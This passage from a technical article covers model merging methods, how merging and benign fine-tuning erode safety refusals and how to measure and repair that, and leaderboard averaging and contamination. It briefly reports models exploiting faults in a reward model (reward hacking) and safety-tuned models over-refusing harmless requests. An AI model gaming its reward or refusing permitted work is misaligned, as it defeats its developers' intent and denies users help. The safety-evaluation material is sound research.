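3. Blend the merged model with the model from the start of the round, giving the merged model a weight of 0.3. The next round starts from this blend.

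During training, the reference model is a moving average of the copy's weights. After each update, the new reference is 99 per cent of the old one plus 1 per cent of the current model, so it trails the model by roughly 100 updates. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point early on and lets it move further later. The moving reference worked better than a fixed one. With no penalty at all, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 updates, largely because the model was exploiting faults in the reward model.

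For closely related models, SLERP of the full weights is almost the same as linear averaging. WARP applies SLERP to the task vectors instead, where it makes a real difference. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so a plain average would have been much shorter than either. The merged model earned a higher reward than either copy. But multiplying the plain average by 1.41 gives the same result as SLERP at the midpoint, so the advantage comes mostly from scale, and task arithmetic with larger coefficients could also provide it.

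The right angle is surprising because the two runs differed only in the order of their prompts. It also limits Model Stock, even for merging repeated runs on one task, which Model Stock was designed to do. Ramé's team found that the Model Stock formula failed because the task vectors were nearly perpendicular.

The team compared their models' answers with those of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Each comparison scored from −1.5 to 1.5, with 0.5 for a slightly better answer. A single run with the moving reference averaged 0.07. One round of WARP reached 0.13, two rounds 0.16 and three rounds 0.18, after which the score stopped improving. The model from the third round also solved 66.8 per cent of GSM8K, against 55.6 per cent for Google's own Gemma 7B 1.1 release. That release had different training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of merging.

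The step from 0.07 to 0.13 comes closer to doing so, though it also doubles the training. The three rounds took 46,000 updates, compared with 9,000 for one run of the usual length. It would be fairer to compare them with one long run or with the best of several runs. On this evidence, repeated merging is hard to justify for someone tuning a model on a few graphics cards.

### Averaging the reward models

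Reward models can also be merged. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained up to ten reward models from the same starting point with slightly different settings, then averaged their weights to reduce reward hacking.

They give a simplified argument for why averaging the reward models' weights should help more than averaging their scores. Suppose 90 per cent of training runs learn to recognise a real sign of quality, and 20 per cent pick up an accidental pattern in the data. Averaging the scores gives the two features strengths of 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging the models' weights gives them strengths of 0.81 and 0.04, nearly removing the accidental pattern, because each of two successive layers multiplies a feature by the share of runs that learned it.

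An experiment supported this. When the team swapped a quarter of the training labels, averaging weights led to less memorising of the wrong labels than averaging scores, and to better accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar models.

They then used the averaged reward models to train a model that summarises online posts. When they averaged six reward models, its summaries won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against those of a model trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the best result. A larger language model both labelled the training data and judged these comparisons. The result therefore shows that averaging made the summaries fit that model's preferences better, but not whether people would prefer them.

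If every reward model learns the same bias, averaging keeps it. In the simplified argument, a feature that all runs learn has a weight of 1 under either method. A preference for long answers is probably one such bias, and correcting it requires better data.

The WARM paper points out that averaging several DPO models trained from the same starting point also averages their implicit reward models. This is one argument for a soup of preference-tuned checkpoints like SmolLM3's, though the paper's experiments did not test it.

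### Models tuned for different preferences

People want different things from an assistant, and training on a single reward fixes the trade-off between them in advance. *Rewarded soups*, a 2023 paper by Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, allows the trade-off to be chosen after training. It trains one model per reward from a shared starting point, then interpolates between their weights. If one model learned to give thorough answers and another brief ones, raising the first model's share should make the blend more thorough. The goal is a set of Pareto-optimal models, meaning none can improve on one reward without losing on another. The paper demonstrates the method on summarisation, question answering, a helpful assistant, image generation and simulated walking, among other tasks. It attributes the success to linear mode connectivity, which held even though the models had trained on different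 rewards.

Interpolation saves more training runs as the number of rewards grows. With three rewards and coefficients in steps of 0.1, training a separate model for every possible mixture would take 66 runs, while interpolation needs three. The developer still has to test the blends, because weighting the models equally may not produce answers of medium length. Interpolation also can't produce a quality that none of the rewards encouraged.

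### Command A, merged twice and then tuned

Cohere alternated training and merging on a large scale. It first trained a general instruction-following model, then used SFT to train six specialists from it, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved text. It merged these, trained six new specialists from the merged model with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and merged those. A final "polishing" phase was meant to repair faults from merging and improve style. This phase began with SFT on the best of four sampled answers to each prompt, then alternated offline preference tuning with online reinforcement learning until human ratings stopped improving.

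This arrangement let each team use the training that suited its subject, such as program-checked rewards for code and preference pairs for languages. It also let Cohere rebalance the skills without retraining the specialists. Cohere merged the models by linear averaging and chose the coefficients by hand and by systematic search. SLERP and task vectors gave no significant improvement.

Cohere found that a mathematics model with the highest reasoning scores could harm the other skills in the merge. The team looked for such conflicts by leaving out one specialist at a time and checking whether the rest improved. Small differences in style or formatting sometimes caused the conflicts. Mixing a little data from the other subjects into each specialist's training reduced them, so consistency between specialists mattered more than any one specialist's peak score.

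Some specialist models used special tokens, for example to call tools, that the others had never been trained on. Starting every specialist from a model already trained on these tokens worked better than taking the tokens' embeddings only from the specialists that had trained on them. Testing was the main bottleneck because the company tracked about 500 measures and had to generate new answers with each candidate merge.

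Command A scored 80.0 on MATH and 90.9 on IFEval, compared with 68.5 and 83.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These scores reflect the whole training process, including pretraining. For the multilingual specialist, averaging runs that differed only in their random seed helped slightly after SFT but not after preference tuning. This is a reason to compare an average of preference-tuned models with the best individual model before assuming that averaging helps.

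### Adding a skill to a finished model

The order also matters when teaching a new skill to a model that has already been through preference tuning. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher, with "grafting", a merging method that draws on an earlier "donor" checkpoint. Grafting improved on the preference-tuned model, but SFT and self-distillation did not at any of the nine learning rates tested.

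On Olmo 3 7B Think, grafting worked best with the pretrained model as donor, followed by the SFT checkpoint and then the DPO checkpoint. Fine-tuning the finished model directly was worst. The paper concludes that each stage of post-training makes the model harder to fine-tune. The ranking of the donors supports this well, but it comes from a single model family. The result suggests keeping the earlier checkpoints, or choosing a base model whose developer publishes them.

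### Choosing an order

Merging first and then preference-tuning the result is the better default for most projects that combine specialists or several SFT runs. Preference tuning then needs only one run, and it can repair damage from the merge. The tuned model should be tested on skills that the preference pairs didn't cover. If any have declined, blending in a small share of an earlier checkpoint is worth trying before retraining, and SmolLM3's 10 per cent is a reasonable first value. No later training will repair this last merge, so the model's formatting and conversation need checking again. Merging several preference-tuned models makes most sense when they serve different preferences or need different kinds of training.

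This advice rests more on reasoning and developers' experience than on controlled tests, because few reports test the effect of merging separately from the rest of the training recipe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) does, though for pretraining. While the learning rate was constant, averaging recent checkpoints gave better benchmark scores than the individual checkpoints. Most of that advantage disappeared once the learning rate began to fall, and in direct comparisons the merges did not beat checkpoints trained with a falling rate. Averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate both smooth out the noise of recent updates, so using one reduces the benefit of the other. Preference tuning often ends with a falling learning rate too, which may be why averaging sometimes adds little there.

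A developer can measure the merge's contribution by testing the best single checkpoint, the soup and the final blend under identical conditions. Outsiders can do much of this for SmolLM3, because Hugging Face published both the soup and the final model. Running RULER and a few conversation and mathematics benchmarks on both would show which scores rose and which fell when the last 10 per cent was blended in.

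## Checking safety behaviour after merging and tuning

Developers train most assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on robbing a bank. Merging or later fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken these refusals, and benchmarks of skill do not show the change. Either process can also make a model refuse harmless questions.

### How a model loses its refusals

A model learns to refuse harmful requests, and it stores this behaviour in the same weights as its other skills. Merging can therefore dilute or cancel it, and later fine-tuning can overwrite it. For example, averaging a safety-tuned assistant with three specialists fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keeps only a quarter of the weight change from safety training.

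The danger is smaller when every specialist started from the same safety-tuned assistant. The safety training is then part of the base, and task arithmetic keeps all of it unless the specialists' changes work against it, which they often do. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on harmless data and tested the 138 resulting models on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the resulting models, compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7 per cent before training. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from a general instruction dataset, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent, depending on the dataset and random seed. After training on school maths problems or medical exam questions, it complied with 1.4 per cent or less.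 General instruction data may do more damage because they pair many kinds of requests with helpful answers, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The weakened models still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao's team fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal state at the last token of the request, and it worked equally well on all 138 tuned models. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the model's answer begins. There, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 per cent for the others. A classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, but the result suggests that a repair mainly has to restore the refusal, which should be easier than retraining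 the model to recognise harmful requests.

### Why skill benchmarks miss the loss

Benchmarks of mathematics or general knowledge contain hardly any requests that a model should refuse, so scores on them can hold steady while a model becomes less safe. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, and its score there rose from 73.8 to 78.2. Its scores barely changed on IFEval (78.3 to 78.1) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (63.1 to 62.8), but the share of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests rose from 11.3 to 28.3 per cent.

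Cao's team saw no such loss when they trained the same model on the same kind of problems. The two teams' figures are not comparable, because they used different requests and judges, and even before this training the model scored 0.7 per cent on one test and 11.3 per cent on the other. The disagreement is a good reason not to assume maths data are safe.

Choosing a blend by its skill scores can worsen its safety behaviour. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended instruction-tuned models with their pretrained bases. For the larger Gemma 3 models, the blends that scored best on two hard knowledge tests had a tuned-model share of around 0.4 to 0.5, so they lost at least half of the weight change that made the model an assistant. Toxicity increased as the pretrained model's share grew, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed flat. The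 flat scores aren't very reassuring, since they measure what a model knows and not whether it will refuse to share it. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety tests of any blend.

### What happens to safety in a merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods passed on a model's misalignment (here, its readiness to give harmful answers) along with its expertise. To preserve safety along with the other skills, they generate synthetic examples of safe behaviour and of each specialist subject, then use both when optimising the merge. This works only with merging methods that learn their settings from data.

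A larger experiment has since shown that a merged model's safety depends heavily on which models are combined. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged each of three instruction-tuned models with either a mathematics specialist or a public model whose makers had removed its refusals. They used four methods and five coefficients, producing 120 merges, and tested the results on 400 harmful requests. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20 per cent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 17 per cent. Adding the model without refusals raised these figures steadily with the coefficient, to 61 and 54 per cent. Mistral-7B complied with 48 per cent before merging and between 51 and 65 per cent after merging with either model.

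Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so switching methods, for example from TIES to DARE, is unlikely to make a merge safe if one of the models in it is unsafe. Most of the apparent safety gain from the mathematics specialist in Qwen and Llama came from an error in how the judges scored copyright requests. Ma and colleagues also found that results on plain requests did not predict how well a model withstood deliberate attempts to get round its refusals.

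Refusals can also survive a merge and displace a more useful behaviour, such as grading how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. Before merging, the first refused 88 per cent of harmful requests and the second graded 77 per cent of medical requests correctly. When the two were merged in equal proportions by four different methods, the resulting models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of harmful requests, but none graded more than 13 per cent of medical requests correctly.

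The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply cancel. The refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer, which gave it far more influence in an equal merge. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because three of the four methods still lost the grading ability when the team trained the refusal model on much less data. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent right, but the original Gemma model scored 0.3 per cent, so part of what the merged models lost may have been the ability to use the answer format. The experiment tested one small model and only equal merge weights.

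### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Safety training can push a model toward refusing too much, often because it reacts to alarming words rather than to what the user wants. Such a model may refuse a harmless question like "How do I kill a process on my computer?" *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore argues for measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance together. XSTest, a common benchmark for this, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe.

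In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a new system prompt raised a model's refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent. Choudhary's merges also answered fewer harmless prompts, 73 to 81 per cent compared with 92.9 per cent for the original Gemma model. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) tested the standard merging methods and found that merging alone doesn't resolve the conflict between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones.

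### Ways to repair a model

A safety task vector is the difference between a safety-tuned model and a version of it without that training. Adding it to a damaged model with the same base may restore the refusals:

W_repaired = W_tuned + λ · (W_safe − W_unsafe)

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) tested this on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Unsafe answers fell from 22.2 to 4.3 per cent in fully fine-tuned models, and from 33.6 to 12.2 per cent in models fine-tuned by training only a small number of weights. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) uses a simpler method, blending the tuned model with the safety-tuned model it came from. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues also made specialist models safer by interpolating between the weight changes from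 domain training and those from safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues compared several such repairs, including their own method, SafeMERGE. SafeMERGE trains a second model on up to 2,500 safety examples. It then finds the layers of the tuned model whose changes point away from the direction of the original safety training, and averages only those layers with the matching layers of the second model. The table gives GSM8K accuracy and the share of harmful answers, both in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

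| Model | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, harmful | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Safety examples added to training | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Safety vector | 74.2 | 11.9 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Blend with an instruct model | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

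On Qwen, the safety vector erased nearly all the gain in mathematics and undid only about half the damage to safety. A different coefficient might have done better. SafeMERGE has the best figures, but adding safety examples to the training data came fairly close and is much simpler for anyone who controls the training. The comparison includes no harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of SafeMERGE's advantage could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

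Ma's team repaired merges by removing part of the task vector before adding it. They compared the base model with a public copy that had lost its refusals to find the directions in weight space that refusals depended on, then removed those directions from the task vector. In the Qwen merge, compliance with harmful requests fell from 46 to 18 per cent, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. The repair failed when the merge used a model that had lost its refusals through further training, with compliance at 47 per cent before the repair and 45 per cent after it.

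Two other methods write the safety-tuned base's refusal direction into the tuned model's weights, without training. This direction is roughly the difference between the base's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, report that models refused harmful prompts much more reliably, while refusals of harmless prompts barely changed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, got more mixed results. Their patch raised the average safety score of public Llama-3.2-1B derivatives by 8.5 points with little effect on harmless prompts or general skills, but the trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper for Qwen3-1.7B.

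It is better to prevent a loss of safety when choosing merge coefficients. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng et al., 2025) did this by including WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, in the data used to tune the coefficients. However, it reports results as an average over five skills, which can hide a loss of safety. Safety should therefore have its own minimum score, so that a gain in mathematics, for example, cannot make up for falling below it.

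If preference tuning follows the merge, the preference data can include two kinds of safety pairs. For a harmful request, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, the chosen answer helps and the rejected one refuses. Pairs of two refusals are best left out, since training on them made Razin's models refuse less. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that safety training on answers that gave reasons, without a stock refusal sentence, reduced false refusals with no systematic loss of safety, so explanations probably make better chosen answers than a bare "I can't help with that". Chhabra and colleagues describe preference tuning as the most common remedy, but note that suitable pairs for a specialist field are often unavailable. There is little evidence on how many pairs a merged model needs.

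### A short test procedure

1. Collect at least 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous, including some from the model's intended field. Set half of each aside for the final test.
2. Run the shared base, every parent and the merge on the same prompts, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Use each model's own chat template.
3. Sort the answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent or unfinished text. Read a sample by hand to check the judge.
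4. Compare the merge with its parents on both sets. If one parent is much less safe than the others, lower its coefficient or leave it out. If all the parents are safe and the merge is not, try blending in some of the safety-tuned base or adding safety pairs.
5. Retest both kinds of prompt and the skills after every change, then run the prompts set aside.

Unfinished answers should be counted separately because they can make a model look safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a fairly low rate of unsafe answers for one small reasoning model, but on one test the audit recorded an answer for only 64 per cent of the prompts.

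With 200 prompts and a compliance rate of about 10 per cent, a 5-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. A model retrained with the same recipe also needs a new test. When Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points and in one case by 26.

### What provenance records can tell a user

People who merge models made by strangers usually start from the download page, where Hugging Face has an optional, unverified field for the base model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face name no parent. A complete record can still show that one of the models being merged comes from a model without refusals, or that a specialist model started from a pretrained model and never had safety training.

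Checking a model's weights can help confirm which models it was derived from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and compares them with samples from known models. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their test. Because a merge is close to a weighted sum of its parents, the tool can also estimate each parent's share. For one merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published coefficients. The true parents must be among the models compared, and fine-tuning after the merge weakens the evidence. The tool can't detect distillation, because a student trained on another model's answers doesn't inherit that model's weights.

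Even a correct record of a model's ancestry is a poor guide to its behaviour. Han and Takahashi tested eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points. Without the pretrained model, the average loss was 3.1 points, and the remaining seven ranged from 14.2 points less safe than the instruct model to 6.2 points safer. Official releases also vary. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* audited twelve OLMo 3 variants and found higher unsafe rates in variants other than Instruct. Merging an Instruct model with its Thinking version to save compute could therefore weaken refusals, even when both come from the same trusted developer.

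## Averaged leaderboard scores and how they go wrong

An averaged score is the mean of a model's results over a fixed set of benchmarks. It takes little compute to calculate, and anyone with the weights can reproduce it, but it depends on several choices that are not visible in the final number. The best-known example is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models from 2023 to 2025. For a time, merged models, which take little compute to make, filled its top places with scores that many users did not believe.

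### Tests, prompts and scoring

Most averages give every test the same weight, so what they measure depends largely on which tests are included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model abilities from many benchmarks at once, notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight. This is also true of a plain average. When tests differ in length, weighting them equally gives each question in a shorter test more weight. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists more than 5,500 questions from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324, so one mathematics problem moved the average several times as much as one BBH question.

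The wording of the prompt and the way a program reads the answer also affect scores. Early on, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the same MMLU questions with slightly different prompts. One had the model write the letter of its answer, another compared the probabilities of the four letters, and the leaderboard's own compared the probabilities of the four complete answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

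| Model | Written letter | Most probable letter | Most probable full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B ranked first of these four models under the leaderboard's method and third under the other two. MMLU scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the same program.

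Written answers are harder to score. In the leaderboard's mathematics test, models had to end with one exact sentence, and many gave the right answer in another form. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that rescoring all 3,751 submitted models with a better answer checker raised their scores on this test by 4.66 points on average. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. The average gain adds only about 0.8 points to a mean of six tests, but some models gained far more and rose 200 or more places in the overall ranking.

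*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the tests averaged in the leaderboard score generally gave no credit for "I don't know". In the multiple-choice tests, a model couldn't give that answer, because the program took whichever option the model rated most probable.

### Rescaling against chance

A model that guesses at random gets about 25 per cent on a four-choice test and 10 per cent on a ten-choice test. To put such tests on one scale, the leaderboard's second version used this formula, with all scores in per cent:

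rescaled score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance)

When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, a raw score of 40 becomes 100 × 15/75, or 20, on a four-choice test and 100 × 30/90, or 33, on a ten-choice test. In Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, any score below chance counts as zero, and each part of a multi-part test is rescaled before averaging. When the model has to write its own answer, chance is close to zero, so the score is left unchanged.

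Rescaling can change an average a lot. In *How the scores are calculated*, csabakecskemeti posted one model's results on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. The model scored 52.8 on two-choice murder mysteries, 30.1 on a five-choice part and 22.0 on a three-choice part, for a plain mean of 35.0. The rescaled scores are 5.6, 12.6 and 0, with a mean of 6.1, so the model was barely better than guessing.

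Rescaling can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's average is 2 and B's is 5, because neither model did meaningfully better than chance on the two-choice test.

Rescaling turns one raw point into 2 points on a two-choice test, 1.33 on a four-choice test and 1.11 on a ten-choice test. It also multiplies random error by the same factors. A score's standard error is the typical error from using a limited number of questions. For the murder mysteries, the standard error was 3.2 points before rescaling and 6.3 points after, which was larger than the rescaled score.

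The chance level can also be slightly wrong. ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, found that about 17 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, nominally a ten-choice test, had fewer than ten. This does little harm because every model gets the same correction, so their order on that test stays the same.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 to 2025

Hugging Face started the leaderboard in 2023 because its own researchers could not reproduce published results. Developers often reported scores without code, or with prompts chosen to raise their models' scores. The leaderboard ran every model through lm-evaluation-harness under the same conditions. It began with four tests and ended with six, which Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists as ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and GSM8K. The leaderboard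 averaged the raw scores.

The leaderboard used a seventh test, DROP, only briefly. It required models to find facts in a passage and then count or sort them, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. In *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user explained one cause of the low scores. Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to a question but then went on to write a new passage, and the scoring program compared all of that text with the right answer. The maintainers replied that they had also found other scoring faults.

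In June 2024 Hugging Face archived the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and replaced it with a harder one. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, which left little room to tell them apart. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, meaning their training data contained test questions or close copies, particularly from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. And some tests had errors, such as wrong answers in MMLU and a GSM8K setting that cut off a model's answer at the first colon.

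The new tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, BBH, IFEval and the hardest problems from MATH. The best average in the first version's archive is 81.3, while Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the second version at launch with 43.0. The drop came partly from rescaling and partly from harder questions.

The second version stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, after evaluating 4,576 models. According to Kearns, its creators said it had become obsolete because the six tests did not cover the reasoning and agent skills that models were gaining. The next day, burtenshaw announced the retirement to Hugging Face users and pointed them to more specialised leaderboards run by others. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models in all.

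### Merged models at the top

By December 2023, merges and DPO-tuned merges of 7-billion-parameter models held many of the top places on the first version of the leaderboard. ajibawa-2023, in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, complained that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, only for somebody else to merge it with others and take first place. Another user described people uploading new versions within days of one another to gain a fraction of a point. The maintainers didn't want a separate leaderboard because some merges were good models. Instead, they let developers tag their models as merges, and later hid tagged models by default.

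The Open LLM Leaderboard's default settings hid merges along with flagged and deleted models, which annoyed people who made merges openly. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this made it look as if merging were a kind of cheating. A maintainer replied that there were by then merges of merges of deleted models, so nobody could tell what data had gone into them, and that after a few rounds of merging and tuning, their scores often did not carry over to real use. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* also warns that merged models tend to score above their actual performance.

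The evidence for this warning is mostly anecdotal. In gate369's discussion, one hobbyist said that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with an average of 66.7 performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. Hitit's team later found that averaging twelve checkpoints gained only about one point over the base model, so the merges' nine-point lead is hard to attribute to averaging checkpoints alone. The merges on the leaderboard had hand-picked parents, and many had been through DPO, which could explain part of the lead.

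The tag also relied on submitters to be honest. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported that some submissions to the leaderboard's second version were listed as not merged, even though their own descriptions identified them as merges. The maintainers offered to flag any examples that users sent them.

### Marcoroni-7B-v3 and its descendants

rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, traced how contamination may have spread from one popular model, Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its developer, AIDC-ai-business, made it by running DPO on a merge called MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. One ingredient of that merge was a version of una-cybertron-7b-v2. The leaderboard had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron for contamination but not version 2, and rishiraj said that both had used a common dataset. Other users separately suspected that Marcoroni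 had trained on GSM8K questions.

All of this makes contamination plausible, but nobody in the discussion proved it. The model disappeared from Hugging Face before the maintainers had flagged it, and they don't usually flag deleted models.

By then many people had merged Marcoroni into their own models. Users traced one line of descent from Marcoroni to Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, a further tuned version of it, and finally Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B. One user called the last two "definitely contaminated", which was too strong because Marcoroni itself was only suspected of contamination.

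Maxime Labonne, who had made several of these models, thought all of them should be flagged and began to rebuild the merges from cleaner parents. Labonne also said the merges still seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models. fblgit, who developed una-cybertron and had an obvious interest in the outcome, argued that leaked mathematics questions could not raise a model's ARC score by two points. This argument has some force, but it doesn't rule out leaks from other tests. fblgit also said that flagging one popular Intel model over GSM8K would mean flagging the whole top 50, and that it would be better to replace the test. The maintainers did drop GSM8K five or six months later.

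A merge can inherit contamination because training on test questions changes the weights, and those changes are part of the task vector. Some users believed that merging made the problem worse by adding up small amounts of contamination from each parent. A plain average of two models halves each parent's changes, so contamination in only one of them should usually get weaker. But if both parents trained on the same leaked questions, their changes probably point in similar directions, and averaging keeps most of the effect. The maintainer who explained why merges were hidden had often seen merges of models fine-tuned on nearly the same data, so the users may be right about those merges, though nobody in these discussions tested the idea.

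There is a simpler way for contamination to spread. People chose parents by their leaderboard scores, and contaminated models had higher scores.

A leak in one test is enough to change an average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how many tests a developer must train on to reach first place. A model that is Δ points behind the leader on the mean of m tests needs to gain a total of m × Δ points across any of the tests to catch up. If it is 2 points behind on the mean of six tests, it needs 12 points, which could all come from one of them, such as GSM8K.

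When Hugging Face compared the two versions of the leaderboard, some models with high GSM8K scores scored near zero on the hard MATH problems. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could an ability to do only easy mathematics or a failure to use the required answer format. The comparison is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than proof of contamination.

### Picking the best of many models

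A merge's score can be inflated even without contamination. One person can make dozens of merges, test them all and publish the one that scores highest. That score is partly luck, as is the best score in a sweep of α.

If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70 per cent on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.4 percentage points. Suppose someone makes 20 equally good merges and tests each on a different set of 1,000 questions. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top score would overstate that merge's accuracy by about 2.7 points on average. With 1,000 merges, the overstatement would be about 4.7 points.

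In practice all the merges answer the same questions, which shrinks the effect. If the 1,000 questions happen to be easier than usual, all 20 scores rise together and the gaps between them stay the same. Related merges also tend to get the same questions right, so only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. If all the models share three quarters of the variance in their errors, the winner's expected advantage falls by half, to about 1.4 points.

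Averaging over several tests also reduces the effect of chance. With six tests of this size and independent errors, the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points, and the best of 20 equally good models would look at most 1.1 points better than it is. That is still enough to decide the ranking when models are separated by fractions of a point.

### Protecting a comparison

As with a sweep of α, the final score should come from questions that were not used to choose the merge. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) suggests private tests, tests with restricted access, or tests whose content changes continuously. A user in the Marcoroni discussion proposed that new datasets have two sets of test questions, one of them never published, so that a gap between the scores would point to contamination.

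Outsiders can't check hidden tests for faults. Users could find the faults in DROP and in the mathematics scoring because Hugging Face published the models' answers. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if people can submit as often as they like, since each returned score helps them choose the model that does best on that test. The leaderboard's results were permanent once published, but that did little to stop someone uploading a slightly different merge under a new name.

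Decontamination is harder for a merge than for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The merge has no training data of its own, so one has to search the data of every parent and grandparent for test questions, and much of it is unpublished. If a parent's data is unavailable, the practical choice is to leave that parent out or to test the merge on fresh questions.

To find out whether a merge is better than its parent, one should compare their answers question by question. Suppose the merge gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the parent gets 680. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 2.1 points, so the difference would be weak evidence that the merge is better. But suppose they answered the same questions, with 50 that only the merge got right and 30 that only the parent got right. The standard error is then √(80 − 20²/1,000)/1,000,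 or about 0.9 points. The difference is now more than two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the merge is better, provided that it was not the best of many tried on those questions.

Each published score and each difference between scores should have an error bar. The harness already prints standard errors, so this takes no extra work. The separate test scores are also worth publishing alongside the average.

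### Alternatives to the plain average

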